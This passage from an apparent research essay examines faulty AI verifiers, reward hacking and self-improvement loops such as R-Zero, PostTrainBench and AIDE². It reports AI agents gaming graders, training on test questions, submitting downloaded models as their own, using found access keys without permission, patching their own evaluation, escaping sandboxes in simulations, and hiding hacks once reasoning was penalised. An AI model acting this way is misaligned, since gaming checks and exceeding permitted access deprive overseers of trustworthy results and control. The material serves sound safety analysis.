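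A judge with neither a rubric nor a reference has to rely on its own reading of the work. Chae and colleagues warn that such a judge may pass an agent that never reached the recipe it was supposed to find, because the agent's answer contains something that looks relevant. Model judges can also be very easy to fool, even when they have a reference answer. When Zhao and colleagues submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases as answers, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Both models are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool in this way.

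### When a 95% accurate verifier rewards mostly wrong work

Suppose that 2% of attempts at a hard task are correct, and that the verifier accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and 19 of those pass, while 980 are wrong and 49 of those pass. The share of rewards that go to correct work is therefore only

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{19}{68} \approx 28\%.$$

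On a task that the model solves half the time, 95% of the rewards go to correct work. For that share to reach 90% on the hard task, the verifier could accept only about 0.2% of wrong attempts.

If the mistakes are random, they only weaken the training signal. In the date-function example, a correct attempt still earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.05.

Now suppose that all the wrong passes come from one trick that works every time and accounts for 5% of wrong attempts. The verifier's error rates at the start are exactly the same. In a simple model of training, the share of each type of attempt $y$ changes according to

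$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its share at the start, $r(y)$ is its average reward and $t$ is the amount of training. By $t = 10$, 99% of attempts are correct if the mistakes are random. If the mistakes come from the trick, only 20% are correct and 80% use the trick, which was more common to begin with and earns slightly more. The average reward is 0.94 with random mistakes and 0.99 with the trick, so the worse model has the better training curve.

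### How hacks spread during training

In an experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a verifier for arithmetic tasks. With a sound verifier, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also accepted certain wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a similar fault triggered by the opening word "Certainly", it was 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a fault that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much a trick increased the reward and how often the model used it by chance at the start.

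The same thing happens with faults that nobody planted. In one experiment, a model was trained against a judge vulnerable to stock phrases, and 94% of its answers ended up as just "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

A verifier that checks only part of the work creates a similar opportunity. Moya and colleagues gave a language model six digits and a table for replacing each one with a pair made up of 1s, 2s or both. The verifier checked only the last pair, so it gave the same reward to a fully correct answer and to one where only that pair was right. A random guess has a one in 4,096 chance of getting all 12 digits right but a one in four chance of passing.

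Weak tests don't always make the trained model much worse. Zhang trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two groups of models ended only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. Zhang also examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Only about 48% of those programs were actually wrong, so the larger set had faults too.

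The rate of wrong passes didn't grow over 400 training steps. The largest group of wrong passes contained 55 programs, all different, which suggests that the models hadn't found a trick to repeat. These were small models in short runs, so stronger models with more training might still find one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports reward hacking during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that didn't mention one. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments responsible. In April it froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings.

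Training with faulty verifiers can also cause misbehaviour outside the tasks they grade. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted computing environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its environments contributed to real incidents in 2026, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to computer systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

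Developers are looking for ways to find what causes such behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help a company find the rewards that reinforce a hack. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But testers can only count the cheating they detect, and training can also teach a model to leave less evidence.

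### Google's misapplied penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to this reasoning during a training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

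The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model used words related to hacking 61% less often, while features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

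If those features track real hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the word count would have thought that hacking had fallen sharply.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The evidence is limited because it comes from two runs and an indirect measure of hacking.

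Google wanted its model to take fewer shortcuts, but had rewarded it for writing less about them. Anthropic made a similar mistake when some of its training runs accidentally trained on the model's reasoning. It traced the problem to several faulty settings in its training system.

### When checking is easier than doing

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and AI-written verifiers would be much safer if this were always true. Solving a sudoku can take half an hour, while checking a finished one takes a minute. The counterexample verifiers have this advantage, because testing a proposed counterexample is much easier than finding one.

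In many other environments, checking is easy because the verifier has access or information the agent lacks. The apartment verifier could query the database directly, while the agent had to click through web pages. A verifier for a planted bug can use the original program. A judge that sees only the finished work has no such advantage.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that had no reference answers and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. The judge was therefore least reliable on difficult work from a strong model, where a company most needs a new training signal. In another study in the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least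 92% accurate improved it.

Zhang cites a 2024 proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true labels a developer needs. Zhang also cites a study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that the verification gap widened by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size.

Checking a solution can even be harder than producing it. A programmer can write the date function from the first example in a few minutes, but no set of tests can cover every pair of dates. A formal proof can cover them all if someone has stated the condition correctly. The only reliable way to check a research plan may be to carry it out and wait for the result.

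Model judges are still useful for finding obvious cheating. Zhang cites a study, EvilGenie, in which the judges detected unambiguous reward hacks well. They do much worse when a hack looks like an honest attempt. In one experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, showing a detector ten attempts together raised its overall score from 0.45 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score for these subtler hacks stayed between 0 and 0.4.

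### One misunderstanding in both the task and the verifier

As in the date function example, a model that writes both a solution and its tests can make the same mistake in both. If both treat 1900 as a leap year, a correct attempt fails any test that spans the end of February 1900, while an attempt with the same error earns the reward.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, calls such shared mistakes "concordant bugs". They were the leading cause of wrongly awarded zeros, and the report's remedy is an independent check.

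A common safeguard is to keep a task only if its reference solution passes its verifier, but this can't catch mistakes that the solution and verifier share. For example, a set of 1,000 tasks might include 50 with a fault only in the solution, 50 with a fault only in the verifier, and 50 with the same misunderstanding in both. If the safeguard catches every mismatch, it removes the first 100 and keeps the last 50, so the share of tasks with a shared misunderstanding rises from 5% to 5.6%.

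Using several models as judges has limited benefit because they learn from similar text and tend to make similar mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Mistakes that match the trained model's own errors are also hard to correct later. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the reference answers included wrong answers that the model itself had produced. A standard statistical correction failed even when it used the true error rate, and only rechecking the references worked.

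An independent check needs a different source of information. For the date function, that source could be an established calendar library. For an office task, a second model could solve the problem from the user's request and the data, without seeing the first model's solution. A person could also read the request and say what it means. These checks are harder to arrange when a model sets its own questions and supplies the answers.

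### Testing a verifier before training

The simplest test of a verifier is to give it solutions known to be correct. This would have exposed the AI-written tests that rejected the known correct fix. One solution isn't enough, though, because a verifier may accept only work that looks like its own reference. A developer can test a math verifier with many equivalent forms of a correct answer, and a code verifier with several programs that solve the problem in different ways.

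The verifier should then reject deliberately broken solutions. For a sorting function, these could include one that drops duplicates, one that sorts in the wrong direction and one that returns an empty list, all mistakes that a carelessly written success condition might allow. Zhang's method takes less work and uses mistakes that the model already makes. Before training, he sampled 16 solutions per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The results closely predicted where wrong passes would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the wrong passes.

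Next, somebody should try to earn the reward without doing the task, starting with an empty answer or a single colon. An AI agent can look for more elaborate hacks. In Rajan's audit, an automated attacker passed the tests without solving the task on 18.4% of tasks in one set with a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. In another study, fixing the graders of agent tasks cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the success rate of honest attempts.

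A verifier that resists known hacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. Li and colleagues trained judges to reject the phrases that had made them accept wrong answers. This prevented all eight collapses that these errors had caused in earlier runs, but a new search found phrases that made the retrained judges accept 8.75–31% of wrong answers.

Comparing a verifier's verdicts with experts' verdicts shows how often the verifier is wrong, but a single accuracy figure can mislead. If 2% of attempts are correct, a verifier that rejects everything is 98% accurate but useless. Developers should therefore measure wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, using the kind of work the model in training produces.

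A second verifier can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the earlier example, requiring two independent verifiers to agree would cut the acceptance rate for wrong attempts from 5% to 0.25%. The share of rewards going to correct work would rise from 28% to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95^2}{0.02 \times 0.95^2 + 0.98 \times 0.05^2} \approx 88\%.$$

A second verifier gives no extra protection against an exploit that passes both. Tests and a model that reads the code are less likely to share mistakes than two copies of the same judge.

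Finally, people can inspect a random sample of the attempts that passed. If 1% of these attempts are faulty, the chance of finding no faults in $n$ of them is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. A reviewer who inspects 299 attempts and finds no faults can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. If one inspected attempt is faulty, the reviewer needs a total of 473 to reach the same conclusion. By the same calculation, the two wrong acceptances among 101 in the counterexample study are compatible with a true rate as high as 6%.

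At ten minutes each, checking 299 samples takes about 50 hours. A company with a thousand environments can't do this for every verifier, so it has to sample across the whole collection. This gives an upper bound on the average error rate, but it can easily miss a few environments in which a hack always works. The sample also goes out of date as training changes what the model produces.

The calculation assumes that reviewers always recognise a fault. At Anthropic, automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the environments in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its rules for dismissing a warning.

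## Models that set their own tasks and train other models

In most of the systems described so far, AI does one job and people use the result in the next step. Researchers have also built loops that combine several jobs. In some, a model writes tasks, attempts them and trains on the results. In others, an agent trains a different model or rewrites another agent's code. These experiments come closest to recursive self-improvement, so they are the best place to look for a system that has become better at making improvements.

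### A proposer, a solver and a check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model play two roles. As the proposer it invents a problem, and as the solver it attempts it. The problems are all about short computer programs, and each round has five steps:

1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. If it crashes, the task is invalid. If it works, its output completes the task.
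3. The solver sees part of the task and has to supply the rest.
4. Python checks the solver's answer.
5. The training code rewards both roles and updates the weights they share.

For example, the proposer might write a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, with the input [3, 9, 4]. Python runs it and gets 4. The solver may have to predict the 4, find a list that gives 4, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. If it has to find a list, [4, 7] is also correct, and Python can confirm this by running the program on it.

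The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proposer therefore gets no reward for impossible or trivial tasks. Zhao and colleagues say they want tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely completes. The proposer's reward is 0.875 when the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, and 0.5 when it succeeds four times. A task with a 50% success rate is more useful for training, because a group of eight attempts will include both successes and failures 99% of the time, compared with 66% for a task with a one-in-eight success rate.

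A model with 7 billion weights gained an average of 10.9 points on mathematics tests, and a version specialised in code gained 15.2, although both had practised only on programs and without any human-written problems. Larger models gained more. When the starting model was Llama 3.1, the solver occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found alarming. Python couldn't have prevented this because it checks only the answers.

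Python gives the loop a source of truth outside the model, though it also can't show whether a task is worth learning. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine in a similar way. Its proposer writes questions that take one or more searches to answer, and its solver learns to find the answers.

### When the answer key is a vote

In most subjects, no tool can supply correct answers the way Python does for code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model supply the answers too. It starts with two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. It then treats the solver's most common answer to each question as the correct one.

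The challenger earns the most when the solver is least sure of itself. If a share $\hat p$ of the ten answers match the most common one, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Five matching answers earn 1, and nine earn only 0.2. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of its answers matched.

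A vote can be more accurate than a single answer, but only if the model is usually right. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose the model answers it nine times independently, with probability $p$ of being right each time. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{9-k}.$$

If $p$ is 60%, the majority is right 73% of the time. If $p$ is 40%, it is right 27% of the time. If a set of questions contains equal numbers of both kinds, the model's accuracy before the vote is 50%, and so is the accuracy of the answer key. A model that learns this key perfectly will give the same answer to a given question every time, so it will look much more certain without being right more often.

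Real mathematics questions have many wrong answers, so a correct answer can win with 40% of the votes if the rest are split among them. But the votes all come from one model, so they aren't independent. If the model gets a method wrong, more votes won't help.

R-Zero's method for choosing questions adds to the problem, because disagreement between answers suggests both that a question is hard enough to be useful and that the most common answer may be wrong. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion weights. Huang and colleagues measured the answer key's accuracy on 200 questions per round, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct.

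| Round | Accuracy of the answer key | Solver's average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 46.5 |

By the third round, more than a third of the answer key was wrong, though the exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o also makes mistakes. The key got worse at least partly because the questions got harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of first-round questions correctly but only 47% of third-round questions.

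Two smaller models peaked earlier, one after the first round and the other after the second. All three models still finished well above their starting scores. The drop in scores is consistent with the answer key's declining accuracy, but Huang and colleagues don't show that one caused the other.

A few rounds of training with an unreliable answer key can still help. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on mathematics by about 3 points with the 4-billion-weight model and 1 point with a larger one, perhaps because it practised on mathematics questions instead of programs. Training with R-Zero before training on human-labelled questions also raised scores by 2.35 points compared with using those questions alone. Python's advantage as a checker should grow with more rounds, because it runs hard programs as reliably as easy ones.

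### Agents that train a model from start to finish

A proposer and solver follow a training procedure that people designed, whereas *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the procedure to an agent. The agent gets a small pretrained model, one GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. It has to find or create the data, choose a method and write the training code.

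In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach programming to Google's Gemma-3-4B, which failed all 20 problems in an initial check. Claude searched for public training data and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test questions. It then started training on 203,178 examples, but the run timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete. With under four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file that stopped the model from loading. The new model solved 28.7% of the test questions, and a last run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost \$4.62 in model use, plus the GPU.

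In March 2026, four base models post-trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across seven tests. The base models averaged 7.5% before post-training, and the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, because the base models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few examples.

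Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports separate results for several of the base models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best among the general-purpose coding agents on Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 33.3 |
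| Health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The untrained model averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap to the official version. The best agent in March closed 36%, but that figure covers all four base models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Other agents were much less consistent. For example, Kimi K3 beat the official version on health advice, with a score of 34.9, but scored zero on tool use.

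The comparison with official versions is also uneven, because the agent trains a separate model for each test, while one official model has to do everything. The official training used far more computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on tool use, where a program can easily check whether a call is correct, and worst on creative writing, where a model judge compares answers.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading the official model and submitting it as their own. Others found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. Rank and colleagues use a model judge to look for contaminated data and swapped models. They give any flagged run the untrained model's score.

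### One agent rewriting another for eight days

An agent's performance depends on its model and on the code around it, which controls what the agent tries next, what goes in the prompt and which result it submits. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco in which one agent rewrote this code for another.

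It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks, such as training a model or improving an algorithm, and sees a public score for each solution it tries. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. A program then runs the new version on the same tasks with the same budget and grades its solutions on private data. The new version replaces the old one only if its private grade is higher than that of every earlier version.

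Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them raised the grade, taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

The original agent always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final version switches between five approaches, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on outside tests. Shorter prompts can leave money for more attempts under a fixed budget.

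With 99 candidates, some would probably have scored well by luck, as in the search for better training code. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the final agent on four benchmarks they hadn't used to select it. It matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the inner loop. But the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so a higher private grade didn't always mean a better agent on other benchmarks.

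They also tested for reward hacking, using kernels that look fast in isolation but don't speed up a real training program. The rate fell from 55% (about 21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 32% (about 12) for the final one, compared with 39% (about 15) for Weco's. The fall is encouraging, but with so few cases, the difference between the final agent and Weco's could easily be chance.

The final agent's code includes an accepted change to the test itself, a patch that stops a private scoring script from crashing whenever a single case fails. Srikanth and colleagues regard the patch as a genuine repair, but it shows that the agent could alter part of its own evaluation. A patch that wasn't a genuine repair might also have raised the grade.

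### Agents that work on safety training

Anthropic has given agents a problem that matters to any loop of this kind, which is how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the teacher is a model with half a billion weights that judges which of two chat replies is better, and makes many mistakes. The student has 4 billion weights and learns from the teacher's judgements. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

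$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 65% recovers a quarter of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about \$18,000. The agents shared their findings and code with each other. They made faster progress when people gave each one a different direction to explore, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

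The agents also found hacks that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they changed the five answers they were least sure of, one at a time, and learned each correct label from whether the score rose. On coding questions, they ran the programs to find out which were correct, so they didn't need the teacher.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on other kinds of data. The best one worked for both mathematics and code, while the other worked only for mathematics. They also used Anthropic's production training system to test, on Claude Sonnet 4, a method that had recovered 78% of the gap. It added half a point, which was within the noise. The method uses the stronger model's preferences to correct the teacher's doubtful labels, and these preferences were too weak in the production data. They suspect that they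 didn't draw out the preferences well enough, so a better attempt might succeed. They didn't report trying the 97% method at that scale.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten common safety problems in small open models. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, each of which got about half an hour on one GPU. Three to five benchmarks measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, so a method has to work on all of them to score well. Methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities didn't count.

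The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks, but only 26% for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. On all ten problems, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which are still small compared with the leading models.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about \$4 an hour in model use, compared with \$150 for a researcher. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting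 the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Finally, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap with some 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full safety training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8. This is unusually close to a model training its own successor. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that measured the result, and that audit covered only the ten problems. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through further RL.

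### Whether the improved system is better at improving

The table shows who did each of the four jobs.

| System | Setting the goal | Doing the work | Writing the check | Accepting the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | People chose programming tasks and the rewards | The model writes and solves the tasks | Python runs the programs | Training applies every update |
| R-Zero | People chose mathematics and the rewards | The model writes and solves the questions | The model's own votes | Training applies every update |
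| PostTrainBench | People chose the models and tests | An agent | People chose the tests, and a model looks for cheating | The agent submits one model |
| AIDE² | People chose the tasks and budgets | One agent rewrites another | People chose the private grading | A fixed rule keeps the best grade |
| Weak-to-strong project | People chose the problem and starting directions | Nine agents | People built the tests | People chose which methods to test further |
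| Ten safety problems | People chose the problems | Teams of five agents | People chose the benchmarks, and models review the code | People set the rules for picking a winner |

People set the goal in every case, and R-Zero was the only experiment in which the model supplied all the answers. Most of these experiments test whether the improved system is better at its tasks. To show recursion, a researcher would have to let the improved system and the original each run the next round of improvement, and compare the results.

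Srikanth and colleagues did this in what they call an ignition test. Weco's agent had been the outer agent for the whole of the main eight-day run, so the rewritten agent had never rewritten an agent itself. For the test, they had the version from step 47 run the outer loop in three runs of 50 steps, and Weco's agent run it in three more. All six runs began with the same code to improve. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the rewritten agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The rewritten agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for three of each to show which agent was better in the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

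This probably explains why Weco is cautious about AIDE²'s progress. The company claims only the first of three levels of RSI and regards the other two as unproven, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* by the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026).

R-Zero offers a little evidence that one round of training can help the next. Training the challenger to write better questions made the solver's training more effective. The 4-billion-weight solver reached about 49 points with a trained challenger and 45 with an untrained one. With 8 billion weights, the difference was less than 2 points. The effect didn't last, since the scores later fell.

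In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Tang (2026) had a single model design teams of agents, run them and judge their work, then trained the model on the results. After two rounds, the model's performance for a given amount of output was 1.2 to 1.6 times higher on four open-ended tests. Tang argues that the loop can continue because the trained model is also a better optimiser and judge. However, the reported gain measures task performance, not how much the model contributes to the next round.

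A system can also get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of its earlier versions to build on. When choosing which version to build on, systems of this kind usually favour those with the best programming scores. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further improvement, and proposes judging an agent by how well the versions descended from it perform. Clune, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see a further limit in the improvement procedure, which people usually write by hand and leave fixed.

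*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) more directly targets the skill of improving models. It generates post-training tasks and collects records of agents working on them. A model can then learn to do post-training from these records. If a model trained this way produced a better successor than it could have without that training, that would be a clear case of recursion.

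### How faults pass from one generation to the next

A loop can pass on mistakes as well as improvements. In R-Zero, a wrong answer that wins the vote becomes the answer key, and training makes the solver more likely to give it again. In the next round the solver may give the same wrong answer more consistently, which makes it more likely to win the vote. The most direct evidence of this in these experiments is the fall in the key's accuracy from 79% to 63%, although harder questions explain at least part of the fall.

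Signs of the same problem appear elsewhere. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that models collapse when they train on text that earlier models generated. Chen and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani, which found that training a model to be consistent can strengthen bad tendencies it already has.

A lucky score can also affect later generations. In Wen and colleagues' project, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. If that model scored well because it fitted quirks of the test, its successors could learn the same quirks. In AIDE², a rewrite that gets a high grade by chance becomes the code that the outer agent edits next. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one such mistake could derail the rest of the search.

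Some of the code the final AIDE² agent inherited does nothing. For example, one rule is meant to stop the agent from picking solutions with lucky scores, but it never changes which solution the agent picks. The rule survived because the version containing it scored well overall. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which other parts of the agent matter, and this could make a harmful part hard to find.

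Faults in graders could spread from one model to the next, since a model trained with a faulty grader may write graders for its successor. In Anthropic's experiment, a model trained in hackable environments also misbehaved in unrelated simulations, which suggests that faulty graders can affect behavior beyond the training tasks. None of the loops described here tested whether such a model would write worse graders.

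Developers can prevent this kind of drift by keeping the check fixed, but a fixed check eventually stops being useful. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that a self-improving agent slows down or stalls once it has learned everything its evaluator can distinguish. The agent then needs a harder check to keep improving, and an AI that writes one can introduce faults.

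Regular audits can limit the damage. Suppose each generation of a model copies all the graders of the one before and introduces a fault into 2% of the sound ones. After ten generations, 18% of the graders are faulty. If an audit finds and repairs half of the faulty graders in every generation, the share stays at or below about 2%. Audits only catch faults that the auditor can recognise, so they miss any misunderstanding that the auditor shares.

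## Choosing experiments and judging results: models against researchers

In every loop described so far, people chose the problem and usually built the test for judging the results. Doing this well takes research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth doing, which results to trust and when to stop. Anthropic thinks that, for now, people have better research taste than its models.

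Research taste includes several skills that researchers can test separately: choosing a problem, choosing the next step of an investigation, inventing a method, judging a proposal, and knowing whether a result holds. Some of the tests are much better than others.

### Choosing a problem

This skill has the least evidence, because the value of a research problem may take years to become clear. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which introduces a test called TastyBench, uses citations as a stand-in. Models try to predict how quickly papers will gain citations, or

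$$V = \frac{dC}{dt},$$

where $C$ is the number of citations so far. The title gives the main finding, which leaves open how models compare with an ordinary researcher.

Citations also depend on how well known the authors are and how many people work in the field. The test could therefore reward a model for favouring fashionable topics and penalise a researcher with excellent taste for neglected problems. It covers only papers that somebody thought worth writing, so it is weak evidence of whether a model could come up with a good problem itself.

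### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested a smaller decision, choosing the next step in an investigation already under way. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Various Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that moment. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

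Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

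How a model would do overall depends on how often researchers take detours. If a share $s$ of their decisions are detours and the rest are strong choices, the model wins

$$0.64\,s + 0.20\,(1-s)$$

of the comparisons. It would win 29% if one decision in five were a detour, and would need detours to make up 68% of decisions to win half. This is a rough guide, since the 20% covers several models and many real decisions are neither detours nor especially strong.

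Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge was biased. A judge that always preferred Claude's suggestions would have preferred them at the strong moments too, so the 20% rules out an extreme bias. Bias from hindsight is harder to rule out, because the judge knew where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had tried the model's step and seen its drawbacks. This probably helped the models at the detours and the researchers at the strong moments, so the true gap between the two sets may be smaller than the gap between 64% and 20%.

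The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments. But a researcher would find it hard to use such a model for second opinions. She doesn't know in advance which of her decisions are detours, and when her own plan is strong, the model's advice would usually be worse.

### Inventing a method

InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye describe, tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). SDPO addresses a weakness of ordinary RL, which reduces each attempt to a single number. When an attempt at the date function fails, the model gets a zero, even though the tests may have printed which dates came out wrong. SDPO gives the model this feedback so it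 can work out what it should have written, then trains it to write that without the feedback.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 finished training before the SDPO paper appeared. Each was given 3,000 GPU-hours but no internet access, and was told to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

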